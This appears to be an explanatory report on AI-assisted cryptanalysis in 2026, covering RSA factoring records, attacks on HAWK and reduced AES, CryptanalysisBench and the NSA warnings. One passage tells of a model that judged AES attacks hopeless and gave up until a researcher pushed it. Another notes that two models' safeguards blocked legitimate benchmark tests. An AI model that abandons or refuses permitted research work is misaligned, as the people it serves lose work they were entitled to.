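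Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896. His announcement, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), gives only the number, its two prime factors and a sentence crediting Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so the details come from other writers. Claude's contribution was to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Weis used up to 2,048 GPUs, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*. Running all of them for ten days would come to 56 GPU-years, so some presumably ran for only part of that time. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says Weis used idle GPUs.

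The work reported for the two records fits the formula fairly well. The formula predicts that RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and the reported ratio is 2.2, though the chips may have differed. This supports the accounts that attribute both records to better engineering of a known method.

It is harder to tell how much AI helped, since nobody ran the same project without it. Neither record involved a novice. Lu had found a factor of another famous large number in 2019, and both Lu and Weis had access to hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Other people were also moving factoring to GPUs. *cuda-mpqs*, a project hosted at Paderborn University, factors the 100-digit RSA-100 in under a minute on one data-centre GPU, and in July 2026 it factored RSA-155, which was first factored in 1999. AI probably mainly saved skilled people time on work they could have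 done more slowly without it.

### From RSA-896 to a real key

The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much computation the same method would need for a longer key. For an 896-bit number, ln *n* is about 621 and the formula gives 2^81.9 operations. For a 2,048-bit number, ln *n* is about 1,420 and the formula gives 2^116.9. The ratio is 2³⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁰. Multiplying Weis's 30 GPU-years by this ratio gives roughly 10¹² GPU-years. The last column below uses the price implied by Lu's figures, about $31,000 per GPU-year.

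| Key length | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 | $0.9 million |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 | $28 million |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | 1 trillion | $30 quadrillion |

A million GPUs would need about a million years to factor the 2,048-bit key. This estimate is accurate to within a factor of about ten at best, because it leaves out the formula's lower-order terms and assumes that GPUs stay as fast as they are now and that memory and the links between machines don't become a bottleneck. The blog post *New RSA number factored* puts RSA-2048 at about 10¹⁰ times the difficulty of RSA-260, while *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts it on the order of 10¹¹ times beyond what ordinary computers can do. The 2026 paper also estimates that AI help shortened the calendar time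 of this software-heavy work by a factor of four to eight. Savings of that size don't change the conclusion for 2,048-bit keys, because engineers would have to repeat Lu's tenfold improvement more than ten times in every stage to make RSA-2048 as easy to factor as RSA-896 is now.

Keys of 1,024 bits are much less safe. The same paper estimates that factoring one would take $30 million of computing, which a government or a large company could afford. *768-bit Number Factored* (2010), which reported a factorization completed in December 2009, considered it reasonable to expect that academics would factor 1,024-bit keys within the next decade, and advised phasing them out within three to four years. Almost seventeen years after that factorization, the public record is still 128 bits short of 1,024. The advice was still good, because replacing keys takes years and an attacker who could factor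 1,024-bit keys would keep it secret.

All these estimates assume that no better algorithm will be found, and factoring records can't test that assumption. A record shows how much computing the best known method needs on today's machines, which sets an upper limit on how hard the problem is. If a new algorithm had the same constant but a power of one-quarter on ln *n* instead of one-third (and three-quarters instead of two-thirds on ln ln *n*), factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 2⁷⁵ operations, fewer than the present formula gives for RSA-896. Nobody is known to have such an algorithm.

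People trust RSA because decades of searching have not produced a fast way to factor large numbers. That record is weaker evidence than it used to be, because AI models have recently solved several problems that able people had been stuck on for just as long. This is partly why people were receptive to rumours of a secret factoring breakthrough in November 2026. Those rumours are best considered alongside the official warnings issued that month.

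### Attacks on how systems use RSA

RSA also produces digital signatures. The owner of a key raises a message *m* to the private power *d* and keeps the remainder on division by *n*, and anyone can check the result with the public key. In this bare form, known as textbook RSA, an attacker can forge some signatures without factoring *n*. The signature on 2 multiplied by the signature on 3 is a valid signature on 6, because 2^*d* × 3^*d* = 6^*d*. Someone who persuades the owner to sign 2 and 3 can therefore forge a signature on 6. Most systems prevent this by scrambling and padding the message before signing it, but some still use the bare form.

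In September 2026, researchers published a much stronger attack of this kind. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it could affect privacy services run by Apple and Cloudflare, and describes it as within reach of states but not yet very practical. *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (TechSpot, 2026) calls it practical against 1,024-bit keys and adds that it lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. A longer key therefore does not fully fix a weakness in how a system uses the key.

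Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, then made two kinds of attack on 1,024-bit RSA easier. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that they reduced the resources needed to forge signatures and to factor keys, and that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes the results as two weaknesses in 1,024-bit systems that the agents found under human supervision. The forgery attack doesn't reveal the private key, so it concerns how systems use RSA, while the factoring result reduces the computation needed to recover the key itself.

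Both advances look modest. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold saving in computation and four billion requests for a single forgery. If these requests go to a device that holds the key and answers a thousand a second, one forgery would take about 46 days, and an operator should notice. If the whole 3.5-fold saving applied to factoring, the cost of factoring a 1,024-bit key would fall from $30 million to about $9 million. That is a reason to retire such keys, but the saving reduces the work factor by less than two bits.

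### Faulty devices and badly chosen primes

*The state of factoring algorithms and other cryptanalytic threats to RSA*, a set of slides by Bernstein, Heninger and Lange, lists several other failures that come from the device or from the primes. A chip may take slightly longer, or draw more power, when it processes a 1 in the private key than when it processes a 0, so someone who measures the time or power can recover the key. Some devices save time by calculating separately with *p* and *q*. If a glitch spoils only one half of the calculation, the faulty signature is correct for one prime and wrong for the other, and a greatest common divisor again reveals the factors. The device can defend against this by checking each signature before releasing it.

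Poor random numbers can be just as damaging. Suppose two devices pick the same prime, giving them the public numbers 3233 = 53 × 61 and 3551 = 53 × 67. Each number may be hard to factor alone, but computing their greatest common divisor, 53, factors both. Primes with a special pattern are also risky. Blake (2026) describes an algorithm that quickly factors *n* if one of its primes is close to a number of the form *c*(*a*/*b*)^*k* and the attacker has the right *a* and *b*. The algorithm does not threaten ordinary RSA keys, whose primes come from a good random generator.

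AI models are already good at finding faults in software, as the 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox showed, so they may most easily help an attacker against 2,048-bit keys by finding such faults. These are also the easiest failures to repair, since a manufacturer can often fix the program and issue new keys without abandoning RSA.

### Shor's algorithm and the Riemann hypothesis

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could factor *n* in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of the number of digits in *n*. His method uses the fact that when the successive powers of a number are divided by *n*, the remainders repeat. With *n* = 15, the powers of 7 leave the remainders 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again, so the period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7² leaves remainder 4. The greatest common divisors of 4 − 1 and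 4 + 1 with 15 are 3 and 5, which are the factors of 15. If the period is odd or the divisors are just 1 and *n*, one starts again with another number. For a real key the period is far too long to find by listing powers. A quantum computer can put a huge range of powers into one combined state and make the parts of it interfere, so that a measurement is likely to reveal the period.

Hardware is the obstacle to breaking RSA with a quantum computer. *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm, and cites a 2025 estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would need fewer than a million error-prone quantum bits. The software is further along. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), a framework for AI agents that write quantum algorithms, includes a computer-checked theorem that a complete factoring program for 2,048-bit keys finds a factor with probability at least 0.99, under mild conditions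 on the primes. Governments are planning to retire RSA because of the quantum threat, regardless of progress in factoring on ordinary computers.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, by the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude, does not provide another fast factoring method. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the primes are spread among the whole numbers. It implies, for example, a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the estimate given by a smooth formula. An attacker needs the two particular primes that divide one particular *n*, which the hypothesis does not identify. Even if a fast factoring method had depended on the hypothesis being true, anyone could have run it years before the proof and checked the answer by multiplying. New techniques in the proof might still inspire work on factoring, but any fast method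 that resulted would be a separate discovery.

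## Attacks on other ciphers found by AI models

AI models have found new methods of attack on some other ciphers, whereas the factoring records of September 2026 came from running a known method more efficiently. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found, one against a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affects any product in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the model had earlier found programming errors in encryption software. The new attacks are on the mathematics, so better programming would not stop them.

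### HAWK and its hidden symmetry

HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme, meaning it is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cipher standards much of the world's software follows, asked for more such schemes. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and was a candidate in the third.

Its security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points, such as the crossings on squared paper. Two arrows are enough to describe that grid, because whole-number steps along them reach every crossing. The arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) do this, and so do (5, 2) and (12, 5), which are longer and point in almost the same direction. Anyone can quickly turn the second pair into the first in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to do the equivalent in hundreds of dimensions.

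HAWK's private key is, roughly, a convenient set of arrows that defines a lattice, a regular grid of points. Its public key is a disguised description of the same lattice. An attacker has to find the transformation that maps the disguised version to the ordinary one, which is the Lattice Isomorphism Problem.

An automorphism of a lattice is a movement that maps it exactly onto itself, as a quarter-turn does with squared paper. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find an automorphism beyond the obvious ones could use it against HAWK, but they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one, which leaves less of the key to search for because knowing some parts determines others.

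For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the work factor fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. A computer performing a billion of these operations a second would need under five minutes instead of 585 years. HAWK-256 is deliberately weak so that people can practise attacking it, and the larger versions remain impractical to attack because the work still grows exponentially with key size. But users would need keys twice as long to get the promised security, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

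Anthropic ran several copies of the model as agents that could search the literature, run programs and send each other messages. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to make it work, and the two argued until they agreed. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

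Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. On 29 July, the day after publication, the designers withdrew the scheme and confirmed that the attack roughly halves the "block size" an attacker needs, which is the number of dimensions that lattice software has to handle at once (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

Reviewers already had doubts about this part of the design. In a forum thread that May, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson quoted a NIST statement that a primary challenge for HAWK would be a fuller understanding of its "relatively novel security assumptions". The model therefore found a serious flaw where people thought one might be, using an approach that earlier proofs had pointed to. It found in days what the reviewers had missed in two years. But nobody knows how many hours the reviewers had spent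 on that approach, so we can't measure uplift from this case.

### Seven rounds of AES

AES is a symmetric cipher, the older kind with one shared key. It scrambles data in 16-byte blocks by repeating the same operation, called a round. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. Cryptanalysts, who study how to break ciphers, attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The margin is large because each added round makes attacks much harder. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) reports that the best earlier attacks take about 2¹⁶ operations for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven.

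The attack that Mythos Preview improved is of a type called meet-in-the-middle. Suppose a simpler cipher encrypts a message with one 20-bit key and then encrypts the result with another. Trying every pair of keys would take 2⁴⁰ attempts. An attacker who has one message and its encrypted form can do much better:

1. Encrypt the message under each of the 2²⁰ possible first keys and store the results in a table.
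2. Decrypt the encrypted form under each of the 2²⁰ possible second keys.
3. Look up each decrypted result in the table. A match gives a likely pair of keys.

This takes about 2²¹ operations, half a million times fewer, but needs a table with a million entries.

In one stage of the earlier attack on seven-round AES, the attacker had to look up all 256 possibilities for an unknown value. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that is the same whichever value is correct. Similarly, if someone adds an unknown number to every entry in the list 5, 9, 12, the gaps of 4 and 3 stay the same, so anyone who files lists by their gaps can find this one with a single search. The Möbius Bridge takes longer to compute than the fingerprint it replaced, so the model also had to reduce the computation elsewhere. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier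 one, depending on how one measures the running time.

That lowers an exponent of roughly 100 by only about 8 to 10. The attacker also has to get the owner of the key to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take 1.3 million years on a machine that encrypted 10¹⁸ messages a second. The attack would still not cover three rounds of the real cipher.

The model worked almost alone on AES, but it needed encouragement to try. In its early runs, it concluded that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher replied that the models tended not to try because they thought the task impossible, then sent three more substantive messages over three days, mostly telling it to look for something worth publishing. The model produced about a billion tokens (pieces of text) in total, again at a cost of roughly $100,000. Two researchers then took nearly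 a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct, because nobody can test it by running it.

The HAWK result is the more important of the two. It ended a scheme that had a real chance of becoming a standard, and anyone can check it by running the code and recovering a key. The AES result is an incremental advance on a long series of similar papers, and its estimated gain comes from a theoretical analysis, but it shows that a model can produce a new technical idea about one of the most studied ciphers.

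Anthropic also described several smaller results, two of which gave practical attacks on reduced versions of ciphers.

| Target | Version attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack found by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | full scheme, smallest size | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | about 2¹⁰⁰ operations | 200–800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ operations | under 2³⁰ messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
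| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | over 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | practical recovery of the key |

LEA is an international standard cipher for devices with little power or memory. The attack on LEA improved much more than the one on AES, perhaps because far fewer people had studied LEA. Anthropic had not yet worked out how the attack's difficulty varies from key to key. Attacks on three other designs, Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1, each improved less than tenfold. If this pattern holds, the ciphers most at risk from AI are those that some products use but few experts have examined.

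### CryptanalysisBench

A company can announce its own model's successes without listing the failures. Fluri and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic and the rest at universities, built CryptanalysisBench to test models on the same set of ciphers. Almost all of its 191 tasks come from past NIST competitions.

The 49 Tier 1 tasks each have a published practical attack, but most of the other 142, called Tier 2, do not. A model tries to break each Tier 2 scheme at full strength and in three weakened versions, for instance with fewer rounds or shorter keys. A separate challenge set contains problems at the edge of current knowledge, such as seven-round AES.

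Each task is a game with an exact rule for winning:

1. The model gets the cipher's source code and documents.
2. A separate program picks a secret key and answers only the requests that the game allows, such as encrypting a chosen message.
3. The model writes an attack program that must work without help.
4. The benchmark runs the program again with new secrets.

Success can be checked directly when the goal is to recover a key or forge a message. In some games, the attacker only has to identify which of two messages was encrypted, so a guess would be right half the time. An attack on these games has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in 780 attempts.

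The scores below count a task as solved if either of two runs produced a working attack.

| Tasks | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
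| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks, because the models broke 14 schemes at full strength but exploited a real design flaw in only two, SpoC and KINDI. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, both flaws were new. In ten other cases the models exploited a mistake in the sample code that a careful programmer would fix, and in the remaining two the designers had left a gap in the specification.

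SpoC is a cipher that also detects tampering. One version skips a scrambling step at the start when the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker makes two requests, one with an empty message and one with a single block, and can work out the cipher's whole internal state from the answers. The scrambling is reversible, so the attacker can then run it backwards to recover the 128-bit key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, using the same two requests.

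KINDI is a public-key scheme whose designers left out a common safety check, in which the recipient encrypts the decrypted message again and confirms that it matches what arrived. They had a proof that the scheme was safe without this check, but it relied on only one encrypted message decrypting to any given result, and small changes to an encrypted message can leave the result the same. Mythos 5 submitted altered messages, observed which ones still worked and recovered the secret key.

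Memory could explain many of the Tier 1 successes, since the attacks are in the literature. AIMer, a South Korean signature scheme, provides a useful check because researchers published an efficient attack on it in May 2026, after the models' reported training data ended. The attack is easier when the attacker can see the same secret used with many public settings. Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 settings, while the simpler of the published methods needs about 109. No model succeeded with 15 or rediscovered the researchers' main method. The models therefore did some real cryptanalysis, though not at the level of the researchers' paper.

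In most failures, the model correctly identified the weakness but then chose a harder target than necessary or gave the problem to a general-purpose solver that ran out of time. No model broke SIKE, a former NIST candidate that people have broken in an hour on a laptop.

These results are from July 2026 and probably understate what the best models can do now. The researchers also could not score GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, because the models' safeguards blocked the tests. An attacker would be more interested in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without a company's permission. It solved two-thirds of Tier 1, but that tier consists of schemes that people had already broken and that nobody should be using.

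Researchers without access to an AI company's unreleased models have had similar results. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents produce large numbers of possible attacks, most of them wrong, and used exact tests to discard the wrong ones. They report eight published constructions that fail to do something their designers had promised. One is a voting protocol that fails to let coerced voters hide how they voted. All the flaws were in what designers had built on top of hard mathematical problems, and none of the attacks broke the underlying problems.

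### The lattice papers of November 2026

Anthropic's next results targeted the hard problem itself. On 30 November 2026 the company published four papers on lattice cryptography, produced with unreleased Claude models and supported by computer-checked proofs. They matter more than the HAWK result because two current US standards depend on lattices: ML-KEM, which sets up shared encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage.

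Both rely on a problem called learning with errors. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers 3 and 5, and every sum is replaced by its remainder on division by 17. The sum 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 is 41, which leaves a remainder of 7, but the scheme adds a small random error and publishes 8. With exact answers, anyone could find the secret using school algebra. The errors prevent this, and with hundreds of unknown numbers the attacker faces a hard lattice problem.

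An *unstructured* scheme with 256 unknowns needs a table of 256 × 256 = 65,536 random numbers. A *structured* scheme needs only one row of 256, and makes the other rows by shifting it and changing the sign of the numbers that wrap round. This makes keys much smaller and calculations faster, but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are built from structured blocks. The size of each block is the degree, *n*, and the number of components is the rank, *k*.

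The most prominent of the four papers gives a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group that had formed days earlier, the running time is about

*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*)

where poly(*k*) is some fixed power of *k* or a sum of such powers. If *k* stays fixed, this becomes *n*^O(log *n*), in which the O allows for a constant multiplier. Computer scientists call such growth quasi-polynomial. It is slightly faster than any fixed power of *n* but far slower than exponential growth, as the table shows with the constant set to 1.

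| Degree *n* | A fixed power, *n*³ | Quasi-polynomial, *n*^(log₂ *n*) | Exponential, 2^*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 512 | 2²⁷ | 2⁸¹ | 2⁵¹² |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |

Cryptographers had expected the number of operations in quantum attacks on these problems to grow exponentially, so this is a large theoretical change. But CIRG estimated, with the help of AI models, that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is 256¹²⁵, the exponent on 256 has to be well over 125. The table's exponent of 8, which gives 2⁶⁴ operations, therefore doesn't describe an attack on ML-KEM.

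The rank *k* is also in the exponent, so raising it makes the new attack require much more computation. The standards reach higher security levels by raising *k* while keeping *n* at 256. ML-KEM, for instance, uses ranks of 2, 3 and 4. The attack gains its advantage as *n* grows. For the sizes in use, it needs a large quantum computer and is far slower than the best previously known attacks, which are themselves too slow to be practical.

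FN-DSA, another NIST signature scheme, uses larger degrees. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) notes that the degrees in all three schemes (256, 512 or 1,024) are still much smaller than the attack needs. Ryan still wants cryptographers to reassess the strength of the schemes' keys.

### What the other three papers support

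The three companion papers concern unstructured lattices and strengthen the theoretical case that schemes based on them are hard to break. Anthropic also reported that it had looked for better quantum attacks on these schemes and found none. CIRG called this meaningful evidence that the mainstream unstructured schemes are secure. The new attack does not directly carry over to these schemes because they lack the pattern it exploits.

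Both kinds of support have limits. Theoretical arguments for lattice schemes are often reductions, which prove that anyone who could break random keys could also solve the hardest cases of a lattice problem. *Understanding lattice risks*, a cryptographer's essay from June 2026, points out that such proofs have applied only to lattices of well over 10,000 dimensions, while ML-KEM has at most 1,024. How much a failed search shows depends on how much effort went into it, so CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much work they had put into each.

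The essay also shows that the November attack continued an existing trend. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry proposed an encryption system based on lattices of rank 1, and others later found a fast quantum attack on its standard form. ML-KEM's designers chose higher ranks in 2017 partly because of advances in attacking rank 1. The essay left open whether such attacks would extend to higher ranks. Five months later the new algorithm did so in theory, though the computation it needs rises very steeply with the rank.

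### The official assessments and the argument over the standards

CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, mainly because a quantum computer could break the systems in use today, such as RSA, with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It also said it was reasonable to expect better versions of the attack soon, and advised organisations to use the highest security level they can manage and to build systems that let them replace a cipher quickly.

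NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to accelerate their move to those standards, starting with the most critical systems. But it also saw an urgent need to re-evaluate earlier projections, because AI is providing ever more capable analysis tools. Ryan advised organisations that already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while hurriedly replacing it would be a greater risk. This is compatible with NIST's advice, which was mainly for organisations that have not yet switched.

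The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more pessimistic about the standards. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main post-quantum schemes were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", because researchers often improve constants that make an algorithm impractical. He thought the field would have to fall back on unstructured lattices, and recalled asking years earlier why NIST hadn't simply accepted their larger keys, but he saw no imminent danger. Once the paper appeared, he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation needed for higher ranks, as Tsai (2026) records in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

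That later statement is the better guide. Improving a constant would help only if it cut the exponent of 2 by hundreds, which is a different task from speeding up a program. A new idea about rank could do that, but nobody can say how likely one is. Anthropic lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, but Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company still ranked them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

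Others were enthusiastic about the research but did not think it dangerous. In *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, who created an encrypted chat program, believed the result had come entirely from prompting Claude. The MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai said it would not threaten today's encryption. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) had called the July results early but "definitely something to watch".

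Claims about lattices have been wrong before. In August 2026 three researchers proved that a quantum algorithm proposed by Daniel Simon could not solve its intended problem and that his analysis could not be repaired (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026). Computer-checked proofs make a similar error much less likely in Anthropic's case, but they can't establish what resources a real attack would require.

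### Attacks based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A separate group of attacks on structured lattices needs no quantum computer. These attacks depend on OpenAI's refutation in October 2026 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about satisfiability problems. The task in these problems is to decide whether *N* true-or-false variables can be set so that they satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every choice takes 2^*N* steps. The hypothesis held that no method could solve these problems in less than exponential time, even when each condition involves only three variables. OpenAI's model found a method whose running time eventually grows more slowly than that. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this does not provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

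The link to encryption is that one can write the search for a key as a large set of true-or-false conditions. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, does this for structured lattice schemes. The cryptographer Nigel Smart credits the text to ChatGPT "with a lot of prompting". If *M* stands for the size of the resulting network of conditions, the attack's running time is

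2^O(*M* / √(log *M*))

The square root of log₂ *M* grows very slowly. It is about 4.5 for a network with a million connections and about 6.3 for one with a trillion.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility until a puzzle has 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the individual conditions), a number with more than 39,000 digits. No puzzle that large could fit into a computer. Smart found no realistic key size at which the new attack would outperform the old ones. These attacks remove a theoretical reason for thinking that certain problems must take exponential time, but they don't currently make any real key weaker.

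### Whether finding attacks makes encryption safer

People trust a cipher such as RSA because attacks on it have failed, so a model that attacks ciphers cheaply is useful to defenders. HAWK is the clearest example. Its flaw was found before anyone depended on HAWK, so the only damage was the designers' lost work. CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* quotes Ellen Boehm of Keyfactor, a company that manages encryption for businesses, who thought the case proved that NIST's review process works. One could equally say that the process had failed for two years, until an AI company tested HAWK for its own reasons.

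The benefit of finding a flaw depends on when someone finds it and whom they tell. If a hostile government had spent the same $100,000 on computing and found HAWK's symmetry first, it could have kept quiet, waited for NIST to adopt the scheme, and then forged signatures. The SpoC and KINDI attacks show that designers who ran such models on a new cipher before publishing it would catch some errors.

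ML-KEM is a harder case because it is already in use. An eavesdropper can record messages now and wait for both a better attack and a quantum computer. Many systems pair ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve cipher, so that an attacker has to break both. *Understanding lattice risks* argues strongly for such pairs, which protect users if someone finds an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers. They give little protection against the November attack, since any quantum computer able to run it could also break elliptic curves with Shor's algorithm. Protecting against that attack requires pairing ML-KEM with a cipher based on different post-quantum mathematics, such as HQC, which NIST has already chosen as a backup. CIRG urged standards bodies to provide more such alternatives.

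Early discovery helps less when users have no replacement ready. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that stopping legitimate research would not stop adversaries. They were defending their handling of other, unpublished weaknesses in ciphers now in use, which they say are unrelated to the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US officials had issued a warning about these weaknesses on 2 December. Replacements for those ciphers exist, so the benefit of the extra time depends on how quickly defenders install them.

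## Official warnings about unpublished encryption findings

Only a small group of people can check the unpublished weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government. The companies have not released a proof or program, or named any affected cipher. The public has only statements from people who have seen the findings or have spoken to someone who has. These statements are stronger evidence if the speaker saw the work itself and if someone independent has confirmed it.

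### From rumour to official warning

A claim can weaken considerably once people can read the work behind it. Scott Aaronson's comments, for example, became more cautious after the main lattice paper came out. The November rumours of a secret factoring breakthrough, which followed soon after, had less evidence behind them because nobody published a method. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, judged that viral rumours of this kind had "proved overblown".

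On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release the same day, the NSA (2026) called the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat". It told everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

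Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call that day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. The two-sentence statement gives no details. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) says he then walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

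On 3 December the Financial Times named Anthropic and OpenAI as the source of the findings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the newspaper that the findings concerned algorithms now in use, not the lattice schemes. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. The two companies confirmed their role on 5 December, after what *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes as a week of conflicting warnings.

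Most of these accounts trace back to the two companies that made the discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI. The NSA had briefed the British agency, and the eight companies include both of them. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that somebody checked the work, though he did not say who or how. The best sign of independent confirmation is that Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, but this is limited evidence because they have not said whether they found the same weakness.

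Some of the reassurance was also weak evidence. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Experts who had not seen the findings could only say that there was no public evidence.

### What the NSA told operators to do

Much of the argument about the NSA's guidance concerns elliptic curves, the main alternative to RSA. Mathematicians have a rule for adding two points on such a curve to get a third. The private key is a number *k*, and the public key is the result of adding a fixed starting point to itself *k* times. Repeated doubling makes the public key quick to compute, but nobody has published a fast way to recover *k* from it on an ordinary computer. The best general methods take about as many operations as the square root of the number of points,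 which is 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit curve and 2¹⁹² for a 384-bit one. Two 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519, protect most connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum encryption.

The NSA's press release and the accompanying guidance, which Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes at length, ask operators to do the following:

1. List the algorithms that each system uses to set up keys, sign data and issue certificates. Look especially for those missing from the NSA's approved lists, such as elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521.
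2. Move to post-quantum schemes, which for the NSA means ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Operators who need to pair ML-KEM with an older cipher may do so.
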